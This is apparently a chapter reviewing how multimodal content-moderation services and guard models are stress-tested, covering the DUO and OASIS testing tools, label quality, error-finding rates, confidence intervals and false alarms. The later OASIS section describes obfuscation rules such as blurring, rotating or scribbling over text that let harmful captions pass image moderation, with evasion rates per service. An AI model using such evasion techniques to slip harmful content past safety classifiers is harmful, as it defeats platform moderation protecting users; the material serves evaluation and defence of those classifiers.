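The filter checks only the seed sentences, so Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 240 of the posts that DUO makes from them. For each kind of harm in each language, the sample had 10 images and 30 videos, with 10 videos each for picture with text, picture with speech, and speech with text. Twenty native English speakers rated the English posts and 20 native Chinese speakers rated the Chinese ones. The researchers gave them no extra training, to avoid influencing their judgments. The raters marked their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

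| Measure | English | Chinese |
|--|--|--|
| The post means the same as the seed sentence | 4.46 | 4.59 |
| The post is harmful | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| The post is realistic | 3.96 | 4.15 |
| Agreement between raters (Randolph's kappa) | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Randolph's kappa measures how often raters choose the same answer, after allowing for chance. If P is the share of pairs of ratings that match and k is the number of possible answers:

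kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With five possible answers, a kappa of 0.84 means two raters gave the same score about 87% of the time, which is high for a subjective question.

These are good scores, and they make it unlikely that most of DUO's posts are nonsense, but they don't show how many posts have the wrong label. An average harm score of about 4.2 could mean that most posts scored 4 and a few scored 5, or that 80% scored 5 and 20% scored 1, in which case one post in five would be harmless. Kappa can't distinguish these cases, because raters can agree perfectly in both. A tester needs to know how many posts most raters considered harmless, which can't be determined from the averages.

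Wang and colleagues give an example of how a label can go wrong. Google's image search sometimes returned a cute cartoon for a keyword, and raters then found the post less offensive. DUO's object check can't prevent this, because a cartoon pig passes for the keyword "pig" as easily as a photograph does, and the post still conveys the seed sentence. This may partly explain why the posts scored higher for matching the sentence than for being harmful.

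The design of the survey may also have raised the scores. Raters had to know the seed sentence to answer the question about meaning, so they knew what to look for, as MMIT's annotators did. Every post in the sample was meant to be harmful, so the survey doesn't show how the same raters would have scored an ordinary meme. Three-quarters of the posts were videos, and only 60 were still images, 10 for each kind of harm in each language.

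### Checking the misses

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a post may lose the harm of its seed sentence and so produce a false error. They report seeing few such cases when they inspected their results, but give no count. Cho and colleagues tested language models on text tasks such as judging sentiment. They examined 967 violations of their relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was that the step that altered the input changed it too much or too little. For example, a "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer to the question was not good evidence of a fault in the model.

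Checking a sample of all the posts, as Wang and colleagues did in their survey, can make the labels look much more accurate than checking only the recorded misses. Suppose 100 test posts are labeled harmful, but 10 are actually harmless. A classifier catches 80 of the 90 harmful posts and correctly passes the 10 harmless ones. The tester records 20 misses, and half of them are wrong, even though 90% of the labels were right. If the classifier had passed all 100 posts, only 10% of the recorded misses would be wrong. Bad labels therefore matter more as classifiers improve.

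Repeating a test can screen out answers that vary by chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong label, which stays the same in every run. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 of their failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in every run. Among the failures they had traced by hand to a badly altered input, 46% did.

### Labels from several models and trained reviewers

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, the project on pictures that are harmful only as a set, uses a different oracle. Its dataset, MIIT (multi-image implicit toxicity, distinct from the MMIT dataset of image-text pairs), has no seed sentences to pass to a text service, so it has to be labeled by looking at the pictures.

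*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* describes labeling sets of pictures in two stages. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) first judged each set, which received an automatic label only if all three agreed. Because the models disagreed on many sets, the researchers recruited four PhD-level annotators. Two of them independently reviewed each set, looking at each picture alone before judging the set as a whole. For a harmful set, they also chose a category and wrote a short reason based on what the pictures showed. If the labels differed or the reason was unclear, the annotators discussed the case with the researchers, and they revised or removed whatever remained ambiguous. The researchers kept 1,434 harmful sets and paired them with an equal number of human-verified harmless sets.

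The written reason is useful because two annotators might both call a set harmful when one sees a drug sale and the other sees a suicide, and their labels alone would look like agreement. Looking at the pictures separately first also lets annotators notice if one is harmful by itself, in which case the set doesn't test what it is supposed to.

However, agreement among models is a weaker oracle than it appears, because models with similar training data can miss the same cultural reference. The three models that helped label MIIT were also among the systems its creators tested. Each had an advantage wherever all three agreed and people kept the label, because it had helped determine the correct answer. To reduce this kind of shared bias, Zheng and colleagues recommend using different families of models to generate, answer and judge a test.

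Demanding unanimity also makes a test easier, because posts on which three capable models agree mostly have clear clues. Models are most likely to disagree about harm that depends on connecting two innocent-looking parts, so a tester who threw out every disagreement would lose many of the most informative cases. The human stage lets the tester keep these cases.

Trained annotators and crowd workers also answer slightly different questions. MIIT's annotators received instructions on seven categories of risk and could apply them consistently, but their backgrounds were in computer science and AI, not in drug enforcement or extremist movements. DUO's untrained raters are more like the people who would see the posts, so their reactions are good evidence of whether a post is insulting. Most readers would miss a coded advertisement or an obscure extremist symbol, so someone who knows the subject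 would judge those better.

### Borderline posts and graded labels

Some posts have no clear answer, even after careful review. A joke about group X may strike half its readers as hateful and the other half as crude but permissible. If the oracle has only two labels, the tester has to assign one of them to the post and will then count an error against any classifier that outputs the other.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, keep the disagreement instead. (This is a different group from the one behind DUO.) Their dataset has about 1.5 million training examples, made up of images, requests that accompany an image and an AI system's responses to those requests. For the requests and responses, three guard models act as judges. Qwen3Guard chooses among three labels, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each choose between two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations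 of verdicts. The researchers sort these into five levels:

- safe core
- safe leaning disputed
- boundary uncertain
- unsafe leaning disputed
- unsafe core

The first and last levels require a unanimous verdict. The researchers placed the other combinations by checking how often each one was unsafe in two datasets that already had labels. Other datasets also use more than two levels, such as the VLSU benchmark, which has three.

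To check whether the levels match human judgment, five annotators graded 600 examples, and the most common grade for each became the reference. The dataset's original labels matched the reference exactly 52.5% of the time and came within one level 83.8% of the time, so about one in six was off by at least two levels. A model trained on these labels agreed with the reference more often than the labels did, with 59.8% exact matches and 91.7% within one level. Training on many examples presumably averaged out some of the judges' individual mistakes.

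Posts that are harmful only when text and image are combined pose a further difficulty, because Qwen3Guard accepts only text. If the words are innocent by themselves, it will probably label the request safe, and the request can't reach "unsafe core" even if the other two judges label it unsafe. The disputed levels are therefore likely to contain many requests whose harm is clear to anyone who sees the picture. Low agreement can mean that a post is borderline, or just that one judge lacked the information needed to classify it.

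With graded labels, the tester must also decide which levels count as unsafe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues count "boundary uncertain" as unsafe when scoring their benchmark. If its 2,000 requests are spread evenly over the five levels, 400 of the 1,200 requests a classifier is supposed to flag are uncertain ones. Counting them as safe would give a different score for the same answers. A tester can avoid the choice by using only the clear cases for the main result and reporting the uncertain ones separately.

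### Different policies and missing categories

The correct label also depends on whose rules apply. OpenAI's categories treat hateful content about an ethnic group as hate, but the same content about chess players as harassment. A test that checks only for a "hate" flag would record the chess example as a miss. A tobacco advertisement with a telephone number may be forbidden on one platform and allowed on another. Wang and colleagues, who developed DUO, speculate that Chinese companies give less attention to malicious advertising than to pornography, partly because advertising pays for their platforms and partly because people there consider it less harmful.

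Disagreement between guard models may likewise reflect different standards as well as different abilities. Wang, Zhu and colleagues added small components to their model to predict each of the three judges' verdicts on the same example. In the largest version, the predictions matched the judges' verdicts between 81% and 90% of the time. This suggests that the judges differ in fairly systematic ways, though these could include consistent blind spots. The researchers describe their labels as training material, not as a universal definition of harm.

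A service may also miss a post because it wasn't designed to detect that kind of harm. For example, Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories for its image service (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), none of which is hate. Wang and colleagues left out tests that a vendor's product didn't cover, including hateful images for Google and Tencent and advertisements for Google and Amazon. The reported results therefore don't include the 81 abuse sentences that remained after filtering for Google.

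OpenAI's text-only categories create the same gap. DUO prints its text on the picture, so a hateful DUO post submitted as a single image would score 0 for hate. Hate and extremism, regulated goods and financial crime make up 48% of the harmful sets in MIIT, and OpenAI's closest categories are text-only. Some of those sets might trigger another category, such as violence, but much of the service's low score on MIIT could come from missing coverage.

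People trying to fix a moderation failure need to know whether the classifier misclassified the post or had no category for it, even though the difference doesn't matter to users who see the post. Better training might help a classifier that misclassifies hateful memes, but a platform whose service doesn't check images for hate needs another service.

### A procedure for discarding doubtful inputs

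Cho and colleagues doubt that automatic changes to text will ever be flawless, and suggest estimating the quality of each one so that testers can filter out probable false alarms. Zheng and colleagues recommend expert review and comparisons between several models. Together with the labelling methods above, this suggests the following procedure for a set of fused inputs:

1. Write down the rule that each post is supposed to break, and check that the service covers it for the type of input being sent. Move unsupported posts to a separate list of coverage gaps.
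2. Run the seed sentences through the vendor's text service and record how many it passes. Have a person confirm that the remaining sentences break the rule. For a model that takes only images, show it the complete sentence as a picture of text and record the result separately.
3. Show each finished post to two people who haven't seen the seed sentence, with harmless posts mixed in. Ask them what the post means, whether it breaks the rule and why. If the test is about combined meaning, have them judge the text and the picture separately first.
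4. Keep the post if both people recover the intended meaning and consider it harmful. If they disagree, ask a third person who knows the subject. Rewrite or discard posts whose meaning remains unclear, and put posts with a clear meaning but a disputed label in a borderline set.
5. Run the classifier several times if its answers vary. Then recheck a random sample of the posts it missed and a random sample of those it caught, without telling the reviewers which is which. Rechecking only the misses would remove bad labels that count against the classifier and leave those that count in its favour.
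6. Report how many posts each step removed, and give the results with and without the borderline set.

For a large set, the third step can start with a random sample from each template and kind of harm. If the reviewers reject many posts from one group, the tester should check all of that group or leave it out. A single average across groups could hide the problem, because a few dozen weak advertisements would barely affect the score of a set that is mostly clear insults.

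## Measuring the error-finding rate

Once a set of test posts has passed these checks, the tester submits it to the classifier and counts the errors. The error-finding rate (EFR) is the share of test posts that the classifier gets wrong. Wang and colleagues define it as:

EFR = number of misclassified test posts / number of generated test posts

Every DUO post should be harmful, so the only possible error is to let one through. That ties the EFR to recall, the share of harmful posts that a system catches. If a classifier catches C harmful posts and misses M:

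EFR = M / (C + M)

recall = C / (C + M) = 1 − EFR

A service that misses 80 out of 100 harmful posts has an error-finding rate (EFR) of 80% and a recall of 20%. Papers about testing tools present a high EFR as a success because the tool found many errors, but a high EFR also means that the classifier did badly.

The two numbers no longer add up to 1 if the set includes harmless posts. Suppose a set has 50 harmful posts and 50 harmless ones. A classifier that misses 40 harmful posts and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones has an EFR of 50%, the same as one that misses 10 and wrongly flags 40. An operator would notice the difference immediately, so testers should count the two kinds of error separately.

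Testers also have to decide what counts as catching a post. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, counts an image as caught if its highest score in any category passes 0.5, because some of the classifiers it covers have no category for hate speech. That rule suits a platform that blocks everything its classifier flags. A platform that sends threats to one team and spam to another would also need the classifier to choose the right category, so its EFR would be higher for the same scores. The EFR also depends on the threshold.

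### What DUO found

Wang and colleagues ran their tests in November 2022, on versions the five vendors had launched between March and October that year. The results describe those versions, not the services the companies sell today. The table gives the EFRs for images.

| System | Hate and abuse | Pornography | Malicious advertising |
|--|--|--|--|
| Amazon | 91.7% | 78.82% | Not tested |
| Google | Not tested | 77.18% | Not tested |
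| Baidu | 99.55% | 96.49% | 99.78% |
| Tencent | Not tested | 76.77% | 99.29% |
| Alibaba | 76.50% | 33.14% | 65.46% |
| ResNet (research model) | 94.1% | Not tested | 78.8% |
| Vision Transformer (research model) | 90.6% | Not tested | 75.3% |

The commercial services missed between 33.14% and 99.78% of the images, and the research models missed between 75.3% and 94.1%. Only Alibaba's pornography filter caught more than half of the images it received.

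Wang and colleagues trained both research models on Hateful Memes, where image-only models like these had barely beaten guessing, which makes their results on hate less surprising. For advertising, they trained the models on 64,832 advertisements and 13,597 other images. Those labels separate advertisements from other images, which is a different task from separating malicious advertisements from honest ones.

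DUO's highest figure, 100%, comes from the video tests. Amazon and Google received only videos that combined pictures and text, because their services didn't analyse sound. The Chinese services received four combinations of pictures, text and speech, so the table shows a range where their results varied.

| Service | Hate and abuse | Pornography | Malicious advertising |
|--|--|--|--|
| Amazon | 89% | 91.38% | Not tested |
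| Google | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| Baidu | 32.58% to 100% | 10.53% to 91.58% | 0% to 7.61% |
| Tencent | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Alibaba | 54.05% to 97.29% | 55.29% to 97.64% | 100% |

Baidu missed nearly every image advertisement but almost no video ones. Alibaba caught about a third of the image advertisements and none of the video ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that Baidu's image and video services use different algorithms. The results fit poorly with their suggestion that Chinese companies pay less attention to advertising than to pornography, since Baidu's video service was much better at catching advertisements.

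A similar tool for audio, described in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, had average error-finding rates of 16.7% to 51.1% on five commercial services in 2025.

### Checking that the services worked at all

A high EFR could mean that a service is poor at everything, or that the researchers set it up wrongly. To rule these out, Wang and colleagues collected 150 harmful images from the internet, 50 for each kind of harm. The five services caught 97.8% of them on average, so they were evidently working and could recognise ordinary harmful images. They weren't blocking everything either, because they let most of DUO's posts through.

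When the researchers showed a whole seed sentence as text on the screen, the five video services caught it 94.7% of the time on average. If one service had missed every such video, the average could not have exceeded 80%, so Tencent's 100% error-finding rate can't be explained by its service approving every video it received.

The image control is weaker evidence about what caused the misses. The researchers picked the 150 images by hand, and the harmful images that are easiest to find may also be the easiest to recognise. DUO's posts also differ from the control images in several ways, including text size and unusual layout. The gap between 97.8% and DUO's results shows that something about the fused posts makes the services fail, but the cause could be any of these differences rather than the need to combine picture and text.

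### How precise the rates are

A test uses a limited number of posts, so another batch from the same tool would give a slightly different EFR. Wang and colleagues report percentages without the numbers of posts, but the research models' four EFRs (94.1%, 90.6%, 78.8% and 75.3%) match 80, 77, 67 and 64 misses out of 85. No smaller test would produce all four figures, so 85 images per test is a reasonable guess, though some larger numbers would also fit.

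The usual way to express this kind of uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for percentages from small tests. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of posts and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 80 misses out of 85, the confidence interval runs from about 87% to 97.5%. ResNet's EFR of 94.1% is therefore clearly high, but the sample is too small to support precision to a tenth of a percent. Vision Transformer's 90.6% is only three misses fewer. If both models saw the same 85 posts, and their results differed only on three that Vision Transformer caught and ResNet missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time. These results are therefore not a good reason to prefer either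 model.

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which comes from the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why this formula is a poor choice for small tests. At an observed rate of 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. DUO's video tests include many such rates. If Tencent's 100% on hateful videos came from one video for each of its 84 remaining seed sentences, the Wilson interval would run from 95.6% to 100%.

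The simple formula also does badly away from the extremes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with a known true rate, and with 100 questions the formula's 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code.

### Posts made from the same seed

These formulas assume that posts are independent, but DUO's are not, because it can make several from one seed sentence. Baidu's 99.55% EFR on hateful images matches 443 misses out of 445, and its 99.78% on advertisements matches 454 out of 455. These totals, inferred from the percentages, are exactly five times the 89 and 91 seed sentences that passed the seed filter, which suggests that DUO made five images from each sentence.

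Five posts with the same caption and different pictures of group X are likely to get similar verdicts. If the classifier doesn't recognise the insult in the caption, it may miss all five. Counting them as five independent failures makes the result look more precise than it is.

A standard correction uses the correlation between posts from the same seed. If each seed produces m posts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of:

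1 + (m − 1)ρ

An EFR of 75% on 425 posts, made from 85 seeds with five posts each, would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way if the posts were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between posts from the same seed, the variance triples and the margin grows to about 7 points. With a correlation of 1, all five posts from a seed get the same verdict, and the margin is about 9 points, the same as for a test with 85 posts.

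Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the effect can be large in tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large after allowing for questions that shared a passage. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, it nearly doubled. On another reading test it grew by only 10%, so a tester has to measure the effect and can't assume a fixed correction. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which for DUO would mean reporting the number of seeds next to the number of posts.

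If a guard model's answers vary between runs, a tester might run it five times on each post. Five runs on each of 100 posts still give a sample size of 100, so the tester should average the answers for each post first and then calculate the confidence interval from those averages.

Even separate seeds aren't fully independent, because DUO builds 100 sentences from at most 20 keywords. A service that can't recognise one keyword may fail on every pair that uses it. Face-matching tests have a similar overlap, since each photograph appears in many pairs. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) advises strongly against using ordinary Wilson intervals for such tests, as they are too narrow. It recommends a version that adjusts the variance for the overlap.

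However, a better formula can help only to a limited extent with just 20 keywords. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions is unreliable in small tests. Adding keywords would help more than adding pictures of the existing ones. Publishing the EFR for each keyword would also help by showing readers whether a few words cause most of the misses. No interval accounts for mislabeled posts or for the kinds of sentence that the tool never generates.

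### Comparing products

Wang and colleagues warn against reading DUO's image table, which has Alibaba first and Baidu last, as a ranking. Amazon and Google received English posts, while the three Chinese services received Chinese ones. Services that work in the same language also offer different functions, and the seed filter may have produced an easier set for a vendor whose text service misses subtle insults.

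The ranking also depends on the format. Alibaba beat Baidu on all three kinds of harmful image, but Baidu caught nearly all the advertising videos and Alibaba caught none. An overall average would depend mostly on how many posts of each type the tester included.

Rates from different tools are even harder to compare. If a service had an EFR of 99% on DUO's posts in 2022 and 78% on another test in 2026, the service may have improved, or the newer test may be easier.

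A fair comparison gives every product the same posts. Testers could keep only the seed sentences that every vendor's text service flags, or keep all the sentences that human reviewers judge harmful. They should then compare the products post by post. Some posts are hard for every classifier, and a post-by-post comparison removes that shared variation. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of two products' EFRs, and r is the correlation between their results on the same posts, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

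√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two services miss 80% and 74% of the same 300 posts. If the tester treats the results as unrelated, the difference of 6 points has a margin of error of 6.7 points, so it could be due to chance. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, accounting for it reduces the margin to 4.8 points without any more posts, and the difference is probably real.

### Why false alarms matter

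DUO can't measure false alarms, because all its posts are meant to be harmful. The MIIT test, from *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, includes both harmless sets of pictures and sets whose pictures are harmful only in combination, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Judging a set of pictures is similar to judging a picture with its caption, but not the same task.

The test has 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. The commercial services accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image for them. They tested the general models and MiShield, a model they trained for this task, on the pictures both separately and joined.

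| System | Harmful sets missed, separate | Harmless sets flagged, separate | Harmful sets missed, joined | Harmless sets flagged, joined |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| OpenAI moderation | Not tested | Not tested | 83.6% | 3.5% |
| Baidu | Not tested | Not tested | 78.1% | 3.5% |
| Alibaba | Not tested | Not tested | 89.6% | 4.9% |
| Tencent | Not tested | Not tested | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.4% | 0.7% | 90.6% | 1.4% |
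| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% | 6.3% | 41.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 18.8% | 28.6% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 9.1% |
| MiShield | 8.0% | 9.8% | 30.0% | 3.1% |

Tencent's service missed the fewest harmful sets of the four, but it flagged about one harmless set in six. Baidu's miss rate was only 8 percentage points higher, and it raised about a fifth as many false alarms. Some of OpenAI's misses probably come from its text-only categories.

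With separate pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best EFR, at 5.9%. It missed 17 harmful sets and MiShield missed 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Opus also flagged 94 harmless sets, almost a third of them, while MiShield flagged 28, fewer than a tenth. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, so an operator who compared the two only by EFR would be relying on the weaker evidence.

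(The published results also list a precision of 85.17% for Opus, meaning the share of its flags that were correct. That can't be right if the other figures are. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless sets, catching 94.08% of one and flagging 32.75% of the other gives a precision of about 74%. The overall accuracy in the same table agrees with the lower figure.)

Joining the pictures changed the results almost as much as changing the model. Opus missed 35.9% of the harmful sets when the pictures were joined, six times as many as when they were separate, and its false alarms fell to 9.1%. Joining may make each picture too small to read clearly, or the model may treat a collage differently from a sequence. In either case, comparing a service's score on joined pictures with a model's score on separate ones exaggerates the service's weakness. The gap was still wide when both were tested on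 joined pictures, where the best general model missed 28.6% of the harmful sets and the best service missed 70.0%.

The result also depends on which harmless posts testers choose. Singh and colleagues tested their Nemotron moderator on several collections of harmless images. It raised few false alarms on exam questions and science diagrams but more on scanned documents, which can look like private information. A single false alarm rate would have hidden this difference. Testers need both harmless counterparts, which are the most demanding test, and a random sample of ordinary posts, which shows how often a classifier would wrongly flag ordinary users' posts.

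### Results for newer models

Companies have released newer models since the MIIT test, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Several studies from late 2026 cover related tasks and include models newer than those in the MIIT table.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) gave four general models 354 memes from the HarMeme dataset and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 at 61.8%. Accuracy combines missed harmful memes with wrongly flagged harmless ones, so these figures don't show how often the models made each error. *MemeLogos* (2026) reports the two separately and found that GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-plus were usually right when they flagged a meme but missed a considerable share of the harmful ones.

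The same tendency is much stronger on video. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind DUO) tested models on short videos that are harmful only as a whole. In one part of the test, the harm comes only from the sequence of scenes. People who watched these videos in full judged 96% of them harmful, while people who saw only the separate parts judged 2.5% harmful. The table shows how often three models were correct, first with a general instruction and then with a list of forbidden categories and their definitions.

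| Model | Harmful, general instruction | Harmless, general instruction | Harmful, with categories | Harmless, with categories |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 97.1% | 44.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 100% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 99.8% | 38.3% | 99.1% |

GPT-5.4 missed 24% of the harmful sets in MIIT and failed on 89% of these videos. The difference is partly due to scoring. *Distributed Implicit Harm* gave a model credit only if another model judged its explanation correct too, so some failures may be correct verdicts with poor explanations. Counting verdicts alone would give a lower error-finding rate. But the models also failed on most of the real videos the researchers collected from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. With the general instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 33% of 128 such videos and GPT-5.4 on 12.5%.

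Gemini's success rate on harmful videos more than doubled when the instruction included the list of categories, with no increase in false alarms. For a general-purpose model, the instruction is part of the system under test, so an error-finding rate published without it is hard to interpret or reproduce.

### When harmful posts are rare

Half of the sets in MIIT are harmful. On a real platform most posts are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and MiShield performs as it did on the MIIT test with separate pictures. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are harmful, and MiShield catches 92 of them. It also flags 9.8% of the other 9,900, or about 966 harmless posts. Only 8.7% of its 1,058 flags are therefore correct, compared with 90% on the MIIT test.

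In general, if π is the share of posts that are harmful and f is the false alarm rate:

share of flags that are correct = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × f)

The table applies this to five systems, again assuming that 1% of 10,000 posts are harmful. It uses the results for separate pictures, except for OpenAI's service, which was tested only on joined ones.

| System | Harmful posts caught, out of 100 | Harmless posts flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
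|--|--|--|--|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 3,242 | 2.8% |
| MiShield | 92 | 966 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 1,863 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 621 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 16 | 345 | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest share of correct flags, although it misses three times as many harmful posts as MiShield. Which is better depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If staff review every one, checking MiShield's 345 extra false alarms takes some of their time, but they find 16 more harmful posts. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, using MiShield means removing 345 more harmless posts. OpenAI advises operators to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

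These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The harmless sets in MIIT include suspicious-looking scenes, such as cash changing hands between collectors, and most real posts are much easier to recognise as harmless. But for at least half of MiShield's flags to be correct when harmful posts are this rare, it could flag no more than 0.93% of harmless posts.

A small test can't establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms on 287 harmless posts, the Wilson interval would extend up to 1.3%. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless posts with no false alarms. Harmless posts are easy to find, so the work is mostly checking labels, and people would need to look closely only at the posts the classifier flags.

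The problem also appears with real posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the Bluesky policy and a random sample of posts. It caught 96% of the harmful posts, for an EFR of 4%, but it flagged 34% of all the posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct. The sample contained so few harmful posts that the EFR could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

The same study shows that a test set with many harmful posts can make a classifier look more reliable. When GPT-5.6 flagged a post in the random sample, where 2.7% of posts were harmful, it was right 31% of the time. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where 83.7% were harmful, it was right 87% of the time. Yet the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the harmless posts in the labelled sample, compared with about 4% in the random sample. It was still right 87% of the time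 because the labelled sample contained so few harmless posts. Those posts were also unusually difficult, since Bluesky's own moderation had got them wrong.

### What a test report should contain

A reader needs enough figures to work out both kinds of error and judge how precise they are. For each system, a report should give:

- The version, the test date, the threshold, any instruction given to the model, and whether a flag in any category counts as a catch. A name such as "omni-moderation-latest" isn't enough, because OpenAI plans to keep changing the model behind it.
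- The number of posts tested, and the number of seed sentences and keywords behind them.
- The number of harmful posts missed and the EFR, separately for each kind of harm and each format, with an interval that allows for posts from the same seed.
- The detection rate on ordinary harmful posts, as a check that the service works.
- The number of false alarms and the false alarm rate, separately for harmless counterparts and for a random sample of ordinary posts.
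- The share of flags that would be correct on the operator's own platform, with the assumed share of harmful posts stated.
- For a comparison between products, the difference in their results on the same posts, with its own interval.

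## Finding out why an input was missed

An error-finding rate shows how many posts got past a classifier but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Take an invented post on a platform that bans tobacco advertising: a photograph of a cigarette packet with "Tel: 555 0100" printed underneath. A classifier could miss it for any of four reasons:

- It did not read the telephone number.
- It did not recognise the cigarettes.
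- It read the number and recognised the cigarettes, but did not connect them as an offer to sell.
- Its policy for images does not cover tobacco advertising.

Better OCR would help a classifier that can't read the number, but it wouldn't help one that has no rule about tobacco. A post can also be missed for several reasons at once, so even if engineers fix the OCR, the classifier may still not connect the number with the cigarettes.

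### Four submissions for each missed post

To narrow down the cause, a tester can submit the same material in four forms:

1. The seed sentence as plain text ("Tobacco: Tel 555 0100"), sent to the vendor's text service.
2. The same sentence printed on a blank image, in the font and size of the original caption.
3. The photograph without the caption.
4. The complete post.

| Plain text | Sentence on blank image | Picture alone | Complete post | Likely cause |
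|--|--|--|--|--|
| Passed | Either | Either | Passed | The policy does not cover the statement, or the text service does not understand it |
| Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed | The image service cannot read the sentence, or its policy does not cover it |
| Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed | The service did not recognise the picture, or did not combine it with the caption |
| Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | The caption interferes with recognition, for instance by covering part of the object |

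Suppose the service blocks the plain text and the sentence on the blank image, but passes the photograph and the complete post. It can evidently read a printed sentence, and its image policy covers tobacco advertising. The remaining possible causes are a failure to recognize what the photograph shows and a failure to combine the image with the text.

Testing the photograph alone doesn't show whether the service failed to recognise the cigarettes or failed to connect them with the telephone number. The platform allows pictures of cigarettes, so the service should pass the photograph either way. If the system is a general vision-language model, the tester can ask it what the picture shows. If the service returns only a verdict, the tester can, for example, put the same telephone number on several plainer pictures of cigarettes. If the service blocks some of those posts, it can make the connection,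 and it probably didn't recognise the packet in the original photograph. If it passes all of them, it more likely failed to combine the picture and the number, though it may not recognise cigarettes in any picture.

The tester should also print the whole seed sentence over the original photograph. If the service blocks the sentence on a blank background but not on the photograph, the background is interfering with the service's ability to read the text.

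When the service allows the sentence on a blank image, it may have failed to read the text, or it may not check images for that category of content. To find out which, the tester can print a different sentence in the same font, from a category that the image service is known to support. If the service blocks that sentence, it can read the font, and it probably has no image rule for the first sentence's category. Vendors' documentation sometimes answers the question directly, as OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* does for its text-only categories.

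### When the classifier cannot read the text

*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes OASIS, a second tool from the group behind DUO. OASIS puts a complete harmful sentence into an image and disguises the writing. To find realistic disguises, three annotators looked at 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. They judged whether each image was harmful and whether someone had altered it to get past moderation. For 240 images, the majority answered yes to both.

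The researchers drew 21 rules from these images. Five change the letters, for example their font or colour. Seven change the layout, and nine alter the whole picture, for example by blurring it or adding marks. One rule, scribbling over the writing, appeared in 46% of the 240 images, while seven rules each came from a single image.

As with DUO, the researchers used only sentences that the system under test had already labelled harmful when given as plain text. They tested services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in March 2023, along with a research model that extracts text with the OCR program Tesseract and passes it to a text classifier. Every published rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 images per test.

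| What the rules change | Number of rules | EFR range, commercial services | Average EFR on abuse, commercial services | EFR range, research model |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Letters | 5 | 0% to 100% | 42% | 86% to 100% |
| Layout | 7 | 0% to 100% | 58% | 44% to 100% |
| Whole picture | 9 | 0% to 100% | 55% | 46% to 100% |

The ranges are so wide because results vary greatly between rules and between services. Changing the font got past the commercial services between 0% and 44% of the time, and blurring did so between 80% and 100% of the time. One service missed every picture that OASIS had rotated, while another missed none or almost none.

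The whole sentence is in the image and any picture around it is irrelevant, so these rates don't show a failure to combine meanings. A system that extracted the words correctly and in order could send them to the text service, which had already flagged them. The research model works this way, yet changing only the font raised its EFR to 100%.

Coverage doesn't explain most of the misses either. Google's service missed 2% of abusive sentences in an unusual font and 100% of those with rotated letters, so the same rule was evidently in force in both tests. (It is odd that Google's service caught abuse at all, since its image categories don't include hate. The researchers may have counted flags in other categories or sent the extracted text to a text service. The paper doesn't explain.)

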